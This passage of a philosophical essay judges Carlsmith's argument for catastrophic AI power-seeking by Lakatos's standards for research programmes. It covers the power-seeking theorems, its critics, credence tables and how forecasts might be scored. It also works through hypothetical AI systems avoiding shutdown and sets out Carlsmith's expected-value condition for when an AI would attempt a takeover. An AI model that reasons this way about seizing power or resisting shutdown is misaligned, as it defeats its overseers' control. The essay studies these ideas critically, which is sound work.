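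Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), attributes this tendency to symmetries in the environment, which is a clear improvement on arguing from human ambition. But the first theorems apply only to optimal policies, and Turner and Tadepalli point out that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal. They went on to study other kinds of decision-maker, including some that learn. Even so, turning a count of reward functions into a forecast requires an auxiliary hypothesis about which goals training tends to produce.

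### Three objections to the theorems

Thorstad first objects that the theorems suggest agents will tend to avoid shutdown, which is not the claim at issue. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that such agents would also gather resources at the expense of others. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whom Thorstad cites, argues that disempowering humans might even close off some of an agent's options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. Power in the theorems also means being in a good position to achieve one's goals, which even an agent that only wanted to save the whales would seek.

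In his second objection, Thorstad replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, where an agent might count sheep, that it can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there, so developers could apparently make agents safe by telling them about it. A defender can reply that a sophisticated agent would notice that Dreamland's states are much alike and not care how many there were. But then we can't infer much from the number of states about whether agents will avoid an off switch either. The result therefore depends heavily on how a modeller divides the world into states.

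Thorstad's third objection is the most damaging. Training favours some goals over others, so the share of possible goals that favour power needn't match the share of trained systems that have such goals. He uses his own values as an example, giving 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping the two numbers would make him prefer robbery, but his upbringing made it unlikely that he would end up with those values. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of bad options would not make him more likely to choose one. Carlsmith accepts a similar point in his July 2024 essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, and credits it to Ben Garfinkel. Most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but that is no reason to think a particular car won't start.

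Whether developers can select goals this well is an open question, and Thorstad's evidence is thin. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It replied that it would not give every living human tumours to speed up the research. This suggests that a clumsy instruction needn't cause a disaster by being taken too literally. But as Carlsmith had already stressed in his report, the hard part is getting a system to pursue the right objective, not to understand it. A chatbot's reply to a hypothetical question is also weak evidence of how an agent would act if it had real opportunities to gain power.

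### What a defender can still say

Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments don't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which doesn't show that it is false. A defender can still hold a narrower version of convergence. Tarsney (2025) develops one in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly in reply to Gallow and to an earlier paper by Thorstad, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024).

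Tarsney drops the assumption that an agent collects rewards at every step. His agents can face any finite tree of choices and chance events, and can rank the final outcomes in any way. He finds at least "an element of truth" in the claim that such agents have reasons to seek power. But he also proves that one often can't say which of two options offers more power without knowing the agent's goals. Suppose one key opens rooms A and B, and another opens rooms C and D. Which key is more useful depends on what its owner wants, but a master key to all four rooms is at least as good as either for any owner. Convergence is therefore a better guide to the behaviour of agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power than to that of other agents.

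Carlsmith reached a similar restriction in his 2024 essay. Before an AI system would rationally try to take over the world, it must be able to make and carry out plans, it must consider taking over, and it must care about results far enough in the future. The attempt must also be worth the risk. His account of that choice can be put into symbols. Let S be the value the system places on a successful takeover, after allowing for anything it would dislike doing along the way. Let F be the value of a failed attempt, B the value of its best peaceful alternative, and *p* its chance of success. If S is greater than F, it should make the attempt only if:

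*p*S + (1 − *p*)F > B, and so *p* > (B − F) / (S − F)

A system that only wants to make one paperclip might be 99.9% sure of succeeding peacefully. Taking over the world would make it certain of success, but a failed attempt would leave it with nothing. With S = 1, F = 0 and B = 0.999, attempting a takeover is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 99.9%. For a system that could achieve only a tenth of what it wanted by peaceful means, a chance just over 10% would be enough.

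Carlsmith concluded that the classic argument depends heavily on the assumption that some AI systems could take over very easily and in many different ways. He called his own report "somewhat guilty" of neglecting these trade-offs and credited Garfinkel, Gallow, Thorstad and others with raising similar objections. He added that he had considered the trade-offs in 2021, but that the criticism had made their importance clearer to him. A Newtonian following the negative heuristic would not have made such a concession about the law of gravitation.

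The narrower version fits the six premises badly. Many systems that barely meet Carlsmith's low standard for an APS system would have little chance of taking over, at least without help from others, and convergence is a poor guide to what they would do. A defender whose argument relies on nearly absolute power should require more powerful systems in the first premise and lower her credence that people will be able to build them by 2070.

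### Which credences would fall?

Thorstad aims his criticism at the premises about alignment and high-impact failures, because the leading arguments for both rely on convergence. He also thinks the disempowerment premise needs the catastrophic version of the convergence claim. The first two premises, feasibility and incentives, don't depend on convergence. The last premise hardly depends on it either, since it is conditional on humans having already lost control.

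Cutting all three affected credences by the same proportion would be a mistake. Thorstad drops the conditions that Carlsmith attached to his premises, and applying the criticism to Carlsmith's numbers without restoring those conditions would count the same doubt three times.

Suppose a reader has a credence of 0.8 in a strong form of convergence. She gives the alignment premise a probability of 0.48 if convergence is true and 0.08 if it is false, which together yield Carlsmith's figure:

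0.8 × 0.48 + 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.40

Thorstad's paper then halves her credence in convergence to 0.4. Her credence in the alignment premise should fall to:

0.4 × 0.48 + 0.6 × 0.08 = 0.24

To judge the next premise, she has to suppose that the alignment premise is true. Its truth would be good evidence for convergence, so on that supposition her credence in convergence goes back up to 0.192 / 0.24, or 0.8. The corresponding figure was 0.96 before she read Thorstad. She therefore has reason to lower her probabilities for the later premises only a little, perhaps to 61% and 37%.

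| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Doubt counted once | Doubt counted three times |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Feasibility | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Difficulty of alignment | 40% | 24% | 24% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 61% | 39% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 37% | 24% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Total | 5.1% | 2.7% | 1.1% |

On these invented figures, the criticism nearly halves the risk. If it led her to conclude that convergence was false, the alignment premise would drop to 8% and the total to 1% or less. Although the picture has no credence of its own, doubting it can still lower the estimate by lowering her credence in the premises.

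Carlsmith did not publish a calculation of this kind after his 2024 essay, and the following year he still gave a "double-digit" probability of disaster. His estimate did not appear to fall, even though he had weakened an important reason for it. We would expect this if he were protecting his conclusion, but his growing pessimism about plans for alignment could also have offset the change.

### How each claim escapes or meets the evidence

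Carlsmith is not certain that intelligent agency is extremely powerful, and there is no sign that he has decided to keep the claim whatever the evidence. Nobody can fully test it until someone builds agents much more intelligent than humans, but systems closer to human level could provide some evidence. If they surpassed people at planning and research but changed little, because progress depended mostly on slow experiments, factories and human cooperation, the claim would look weaker. His lists of reassuring developments don't include a result like this.

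As worded, the claim that building such agents is playing with fire can't be tested against evidence. A child who plays with matches and doesn't get burned has still played with fire. Similarly, if people built highly intelligent agents without any disaster, someone could still say they had been lucky. The claim needs a probability before observations can count for or against it, and Carlsmith tries to supply one with his six premises. He has not ruled out revising the claim, and he criticises the best-known argument for it.

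Instrumental convergence has a weak form that is close to certain. Carlsmith writes that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition", and he uses "power" to mean whatever helps many different agents pursue many different objectives. No observation could refute that claim, but it also doesn't predict what any particular system will do. The strong form, that a wide range of capable systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity, could be refuted. Experiments can bear on it, and Carlsmith has restricted it in response to critics.

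But a person could still protect the strong form by switching between the two, defending the weak form when challenged and relying on the strong one when estimating the risk. She might do this without noticing, and Carlsmith warns in his report about sliding between weaker and stronger concepts during an argument. His 2024 list of conditions makes the switch easier to catch, because a critic can ask which conditions a given system meets and how good its chances of taking over would have to be.

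## Is a set of revisable bets still a research programme?

Suppose Carlsmith has not decided to protect any part of his argument, and would give up any premise, the list of premises or the picture behind them given enough evidence. Lakatos thought that the researchers in a programme stay together partly because they agree on what to leave unquestioned. Without such an agreement, the six premises might just be six opinions that one person happened to publish together.

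### One report or a series?

It may be a mistake to ask whether a single report has a hard core. In his 1970 essay in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, Lakatos called it a category mistake to describe one theory on its own as scientific or unscientific. A critic has to know what the theory replaced and whether the change predicted anything new. A hard core is what people keep while they change everything else, so identifying one also requires comparing versions.

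But Carlsmith's report belongs to a series. Other writers made similar arguments before him, he raised his own total in 2022, and in 2024 he restricted the claim that capable planners seek power. Raising the total from 5% to over 10% fails Lakatos's test. It predicts no new fact, since every observation possible at 5% is also possible at 10%. The 2024 essay, however, implies that whether a system attempts a takeover will depend on its chance of success and on how much it could achieve peacefully. Researchers could vary both in a simulated setting. Someone who thought that misaligned planners seek power whatever their prospects would expect this to make no difference. If takeover attempts varied as Carlsmith's condition implies, Lakatos could call the revision progressive.

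The verdict also depends on where the series begins. In *Imre Lakatos: A Critical Appraisal*, Leslie Allan (2016) notes that, as Lakatos admitted, critics can reconstruct a programme's core only with hindsight. Allan adds that they lack clear rules for choosing what to include. A critic who starts the series with writers who expected a sudden leap in AI capabilities can say that the leap hasn't come and that Carlsmith retreated from the prediction. This criticism doesn't apply if the series starts with Carlsmith in 2021, because it then contains no such prediction.

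Treating the report as one version among several limits what a refutation can achieve. Lakatos complained that Karl Popper had called Marxism both irrefutable and refuted, when its core was irrefutable and a particular version had been refuted. Critics who showed that one of Carlsmith's premises was false would refute his 2021 argument but not every argument of its kind. A defender could correctly reply that the general case survives, but that reply would not support Carlsmith's 5% estimate.

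### A Newtonian who offered to change the law

Even in Lakatos's favourite example, not everyone treated the core as untouchable. The moon's path round the earth is roughly an ellipse, and its nearest and farthest points slowly travel round the earth, completing a circuit in about nine years. Newton could account for only half of this motion, a separate puzzle from the moon's apparent speeding-up. On 15 November 1747 the mathematician Alexis Clairaut told the Academy of Sciences in Paris that the inverse-square law kept giving him a period of 18 years. As Bodenmann (2010) recounts in *The 18th-century battle over lunar motion*, he proposed to amend the law by adding a second term. With *r* for the distance between two bodies and *k* for a constant, the attraction would be proportional to:

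1/*r*² + *k*/*r*³

The second term is *k*/*r* times the first, so it matters less at greater distances. The sun is about 390 times as far from the earth as the moon is, so relative to the first term, the correction is about 390 times smaller for the earth's orbit than for the moon's. Clairaut could therefore change the moon's predicted motion a great deal and the earth's hardly at all.

The naturalist Buffon defended the inverse-square law on metaphysical grounds and contributed no mathematics. Leonhard Euler agreed that the law seemed to fail for the moon, but objected that Clairaut's extra term would be too large for Mercury, which is close to the sun. Jean le Rond d'Alembert kept the law and suggested that a magnetic force also acted on the moon. In May 1749 Clairaut withdrew his proposal. He had found that the original law gave the right motion once he included some small terms he had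 left out of his approximation. Euler spent March 1751 checking the calculation and then worked out his own lunar theory, which kept Newton's law.

Musgrave argued in 1976 that Lakatos was wrong to say that scientists declare a core irrefutable. According to Allan, who agrees with him, Musgrave drew his evidence from the Newtonian programme, including proposals to change the mathematical form of the law of gravitation. Clairaut found the fault without following the negative heuristic, though a defender of Lakatos could reply that the fault did lie outside the core, where Clairaut would have looked had he followed it. It would also be odd to say that astronomers had no research programme between 1747 and 1749, when they were working on the same problem with the same mathematics and agreed on what would count as solving it.

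If scientists don't protect a core by decree, something else must explain why it lasts. Allan suggests that they keep it because changing it would mean losing an explanation. Light from a lamp spreads over a sphere whose area is 4π*r*², so at twice the distance it is a quarter as bright. Newtonians could understand gravity in the same way, and later electrical and magnetic attraction too. If the law of gravity had an extra term, gravity would no longer fit this pattern. This is a good reason to keep the law, but enough contrary evidence could outweigh it.

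The same could be true of instrumental convergence. Anyone who drops it needs another reason to expect that AI systems with faulty objectives would resist correction instead of just working badly. A reader might therefore keep the claim while giving it a credence well below 1.

### Time for a young programme

The argument for protecting a core by decision is that people may otherwise give up on a theory too early. Lakatos wrote that Newton's theory faced an "ocean" of anomalies when it first appeared, and that Newton's followers resolved many of them by showing that the observations were wrong. In 1694 Newton visited the Astronomer Royal, John Flamsteed, and explained how to reinterpret data that contradicted his theory of the moon. He also taught Flamsteed a better account of how the atmosphere bends light, and Flamsteed corrected his figures. Had Newton accepted the original data, he might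 have abandoned a good theory because of measurement errors.

Branahl reads Lakatos as allowing that new programmes may need special protection while they develop. Early verdicts can be wrong. In 1974 Peter Urbach, who worked closely with Lakatos, judged that the programme of explaining IQ differences between groups by their environment was degenerating. But in 1987, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Flynn reported large rises in scores from one generation to the next. Heredity couldn't explain these rises, and the environmental programme took the lead.

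Someone who follows the evidence premise by premise seems to lose this protection, but she can lower her credence in a premise and keep studying it. If a few years of reassuring results halved her credence in the alignment premise, she might stop work just before the important evidence arrived. She could also carry on, just as a geologist may spend two years exploring a site that she thinks has a 10% chance of holding oil, because a discovery would be worth so much. The geologist does nothing wrong as long as she gives her investors the same 10% estimate.

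Researchers can therefore persist with a programme without letting their persistence affect the probabilities they publish. This separation matters more for Carlsmith than for Newton, because readers use an estimate of AI risk to decide what to do now. It may still have a drawback, since people find it hard to spend a career on a claim they think is probably false. If everyone makes the same update at once, a field can lose its researchers, whereas Lakatos wanted rival programmes to coexist.

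Paul Feyerabend saw a dilemma in this tolerance, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers still unanswered. If Lakatos tells scientists to abandon degenerating programmes, they will abandon some that would have recovered, but if he gives no advice, his verdicts have no practical consequences. Lakatos replied that he was appraising programmes, not giving advice, and that scientists could persist with a failing one as long as they admitted its failures. By that standard, supporters of an argument made of probabilities should publish their forecasts and how those forecasts turned out.

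### What could hold the bets together

Multiplying the probabilities of six claims doesn't make them a research programme, because the same can be done with six unrelated claims. Lakatos faced a version of this problem, which he called the tacking paradox. Under his definitions, a biologist could make a theory of inheritance look progressive by adding a prediction about next month's weather, provided it came true. To rule this out, he borrowed Feyerabend's requirement that new claims be connected to the old ones "more intimately than by mere conjunction".

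Carlsmith's premises meet this requirement without a protected core. They share the definitions of an APS system and of practical PS-alignment, so evidence about such systems can affect several credences at once. The fifth premise is that the damaging power-seeking described in the fourth will grow into disempowerment, and the sixth is that this disempowerment will be a catastrophe. All six premises support the same conclusion, which gives people a reason to care about evidence on any of them.

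A positive heuristic would add guidance on what to investigate next. The probabilities supply some of this. Let *T* be the total and *c* the credence in one premise. If people learned that the premise was true and kept their other credences, the total would rise to *T*/*c*. If they learned that it was false, the risk by this route would fall to zero. The average size of the change is:

*c*(*T*/*c* − *T*) + (1 − *c*)*T* = 2*T*(1 − *c*)

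With Carlsmith's 2021 figures, fully answering the question about alignment would change the overall risk estimate by about 6 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for feasibility and 2 for incentives. Fully answering the question about disempowerment would also change it by 6 points, but nobody could do that in time to use the answer. On this reasoning, researchers should work on alignment first.

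Newton's positive heuristic also included a plan for replacing his early models, and Carlsmith could make a similar plan. His first version treats the years to 2070 as a single period, but a second could give a separate alignment credence for each decade in which APS systems might arrive. A third could add a factor for how competently institutions respond to danger, which affects several premises, and a fourth could represent many developers instead of leaving readers to imagine one. He could justify these changes without waiting for a prediction to fail. Carlsmith has said he hoped to try versions built around shared factors, so he has at least part of such a plan.

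### Scoring forecasts against a rival's

Lakatos contrasted several standards of intellectual honesty. One was to state how probable a hypothesis is given the evidence. His own was to put forward theories that predict new facts, and to reject a theory once a more powerful one has superseded it. Carlsmith clearly meets the first standard. To meet Lakatos's own, Carlsmith's argument would have to predict things that its rivals don't.

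Forecasters can measure this by comparing probabilities. Suppose one gives an 80% chance that a certain event will happen by the end of 2028, and another gives 30%. A reader who trusts them equally sees the event happen. The odds that the first forecaster has the better view of the subject should shift by:

0.8 / 0.3 = 2.7

The reader should now favour the first forecaster by 2.7 to 1, a credence of about 73%. If the date passes without the event, the odds shift by 0.7 / 0.2, or 3.5 to 1, in favour of the second. A single result is weak evidence, but several together can be strong. If the forecasters gave the same probabilities for five separate events and all five happened, the combined shift would be about 135 to 1 in favour of the first. If only three happened, it would be about 1.5 to 1. These figures assume that each forecaster's probability for an event already takes account of the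 earlier results.

Lakatos's novel predictions are the extreme case. Suppose an astronomer in 1846 expected a new planet somewhere in the band of sky where planets travel, but had no idea where. She would give it a 2 in 360 chance of lying within one degree of any chosen point along the band. If a colleague trusted Le Verrier enough to give his predicted position a 50% chance of being that accurate, the discovery of Neptune within one degree of it would multiply the odds in the colleague's favour by 90. When both sides give an outcome about the same probability, the ratio of their probabilities is close to 1 and the outcome barely changes the odds.

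The two standards treat predictions that extend a trend differently. Someone who has seen one white swan and predicts that all swans are white will be right if the next swan is white, but Lakatos doesn't count this as progress. A forecaster who extends METR's chart of task lengths may outscore a sceptic without having any idea whether capable planners seek power. She would deserve credit as a forecaster, but her success wouldn't show that Carlsmith's reasons were sound. The tacking paradox can also return here, since anyone can improve a score by adding easy questions. To prevent this, each forecaster should say beforehand how much an event would change her credence in the premise it is meant to test.

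Probability theory and Lakatos's methodology also seem to conflict over whether it matters when evidence was obtained. John Maynard Keynes pointed out that the probability of a theory, given some evidence, can't depend on when people obtained the evidence. Lakatos at first counted a fact in a theory's favour only if the theory had anticipated it. He later accepted an amendment from his colleague Elie Zahar, by which a known fact also counts if nobody designed the theory to explain it, as Mercury's orbit does for Einstein's theory of general relativity. People estimating probabilities still have a practical reason to prefer forecasts made in advance, because nobody can adjust them to fit the result.

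The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report gave rival probabilities. The table compares his 2021 credences with their 2023 medians, which it treats as one forecaster's view. Each figure is conditional on the earlier premises coming true.

| Premise | Odds shift if true | Odds shift if false | Could anyone score it as worded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 1.2 to 1 for the superforecasters | 1.8 to 1 for Carlsmith | Nearly, with an agreed test for an APS system |
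| Incentives | 1.1 to 1 for the superforecasters | 2 to 1 for Carlsmith | No, "strong" is too vague |
| Alignment | 1.5 to 1 for the superforecasters | 1.4 to 1 for Carlsmith | No, "much harder" has no unit |
| High-impact failures | 2.6 to 1 for Carlsmith | 2.1 to 1 for the superforecasters | Nearly, if people agree on what caused the damage |
| Disempowerment | 8 to 1 for Carlsmith | 1.6 to 1 for the superforecasters | Only if false, since people who had lost control could not use the score |
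| Catastrophe | 2.4 to 1 for Carlsmith | 12 to 1 for the superforecasters | No, it is largely a value judgement |

The largest possible shifts are in the last two rows, where scores would be least useful. The overall estimates are even less informative. If Carlsmith's estimate is exactly 10% and the superforecasters' is 1%, reaching 2070 without a catastrophe would shift the odds in the superforecasters' favour by only 0.99 / 0.90, or 1.1 to 1.

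Useful scores therefore have to come from narrower questions with earlier dates. Forecasters could give probabilities that an AI system will complete half of a set of month-long research tasks by 2029, or that making a certain kind of agent safe will raise its cost by more than half. The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 fits Carlsmith's view that capable agents may take unauthorised means to an end, but he had published no probability for an event of that kind by that date, so readers can only guess how surprised he and his critics should have been.

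Lakatos also held that nobody can falsify a theory until a better one emerges. Critics who offer only a lower overall probability haven't yet supplied a rival theory in his sense. They could supply one by naming something they expect to see as AI systems improve, such as repairs that keep working in more capable models, and giving it a higher probability than Carlsmith would.

### Is the argument stagnant?

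If decisive evidence is decades away, neither "progressive" nor "degenerating" may seem a fair description. Branahl calls a programme stagnant if it meets four conditions:

1. Its members recognise that it has gone too long without empirical success.
2. No rival programme is doing better.
3. The obstacle is an outside limit, such as cost or technology, and not a fault in the theory or the question.
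4. The problem is too important to abandon.

His main examples come from fundamental physics. Some theories predict particles at energies of around 10¹⁵ gigaelectronvolts, while present colliders reach about 10⁴. Even if one of these theories is correct in nearly every detail, physicists could wait centuries for direct evidence.

Carlsmith's argument as a whole doesn't meet the first condition, because it is only five years old and new evidence about feasibility and alignment is still coming in. Whether it meets the second depends on forecasts that are mostly still unscored. Many people consider the problem too important to abandon, but part of their reason is the size of the risk, which the argument is supposed to establish.

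The premises differ on the third condition. Nobody can test the disempowerment premise directly without APS systems, which is an outside limit. It is an unusual one because people worried about AI hope the decisive experiment never takes place, whereas physicists would gladly build a larger collider if they could afford it. But Carlsmith or his readers could remove the vagueness of "much harder" by agreeing on a measure, so a lack of progress there would be their own fault.

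"Stagnant" might therefore come to fit the disempowerment premise, but it doesn't fit the argument as a whole. Even there, it would need a time limit, or it could be used to excuse any amount of waiting. Branahl declines to set a single limit for all fields, but he suggests that a cautious one might be the remaining lifetime of the people who proposed the theory. Carlsmith chose 2070 partly because he could expect to live that long. If he or a successor moves the date to 2120, readers can ask which forecasts made before 2070 came true.
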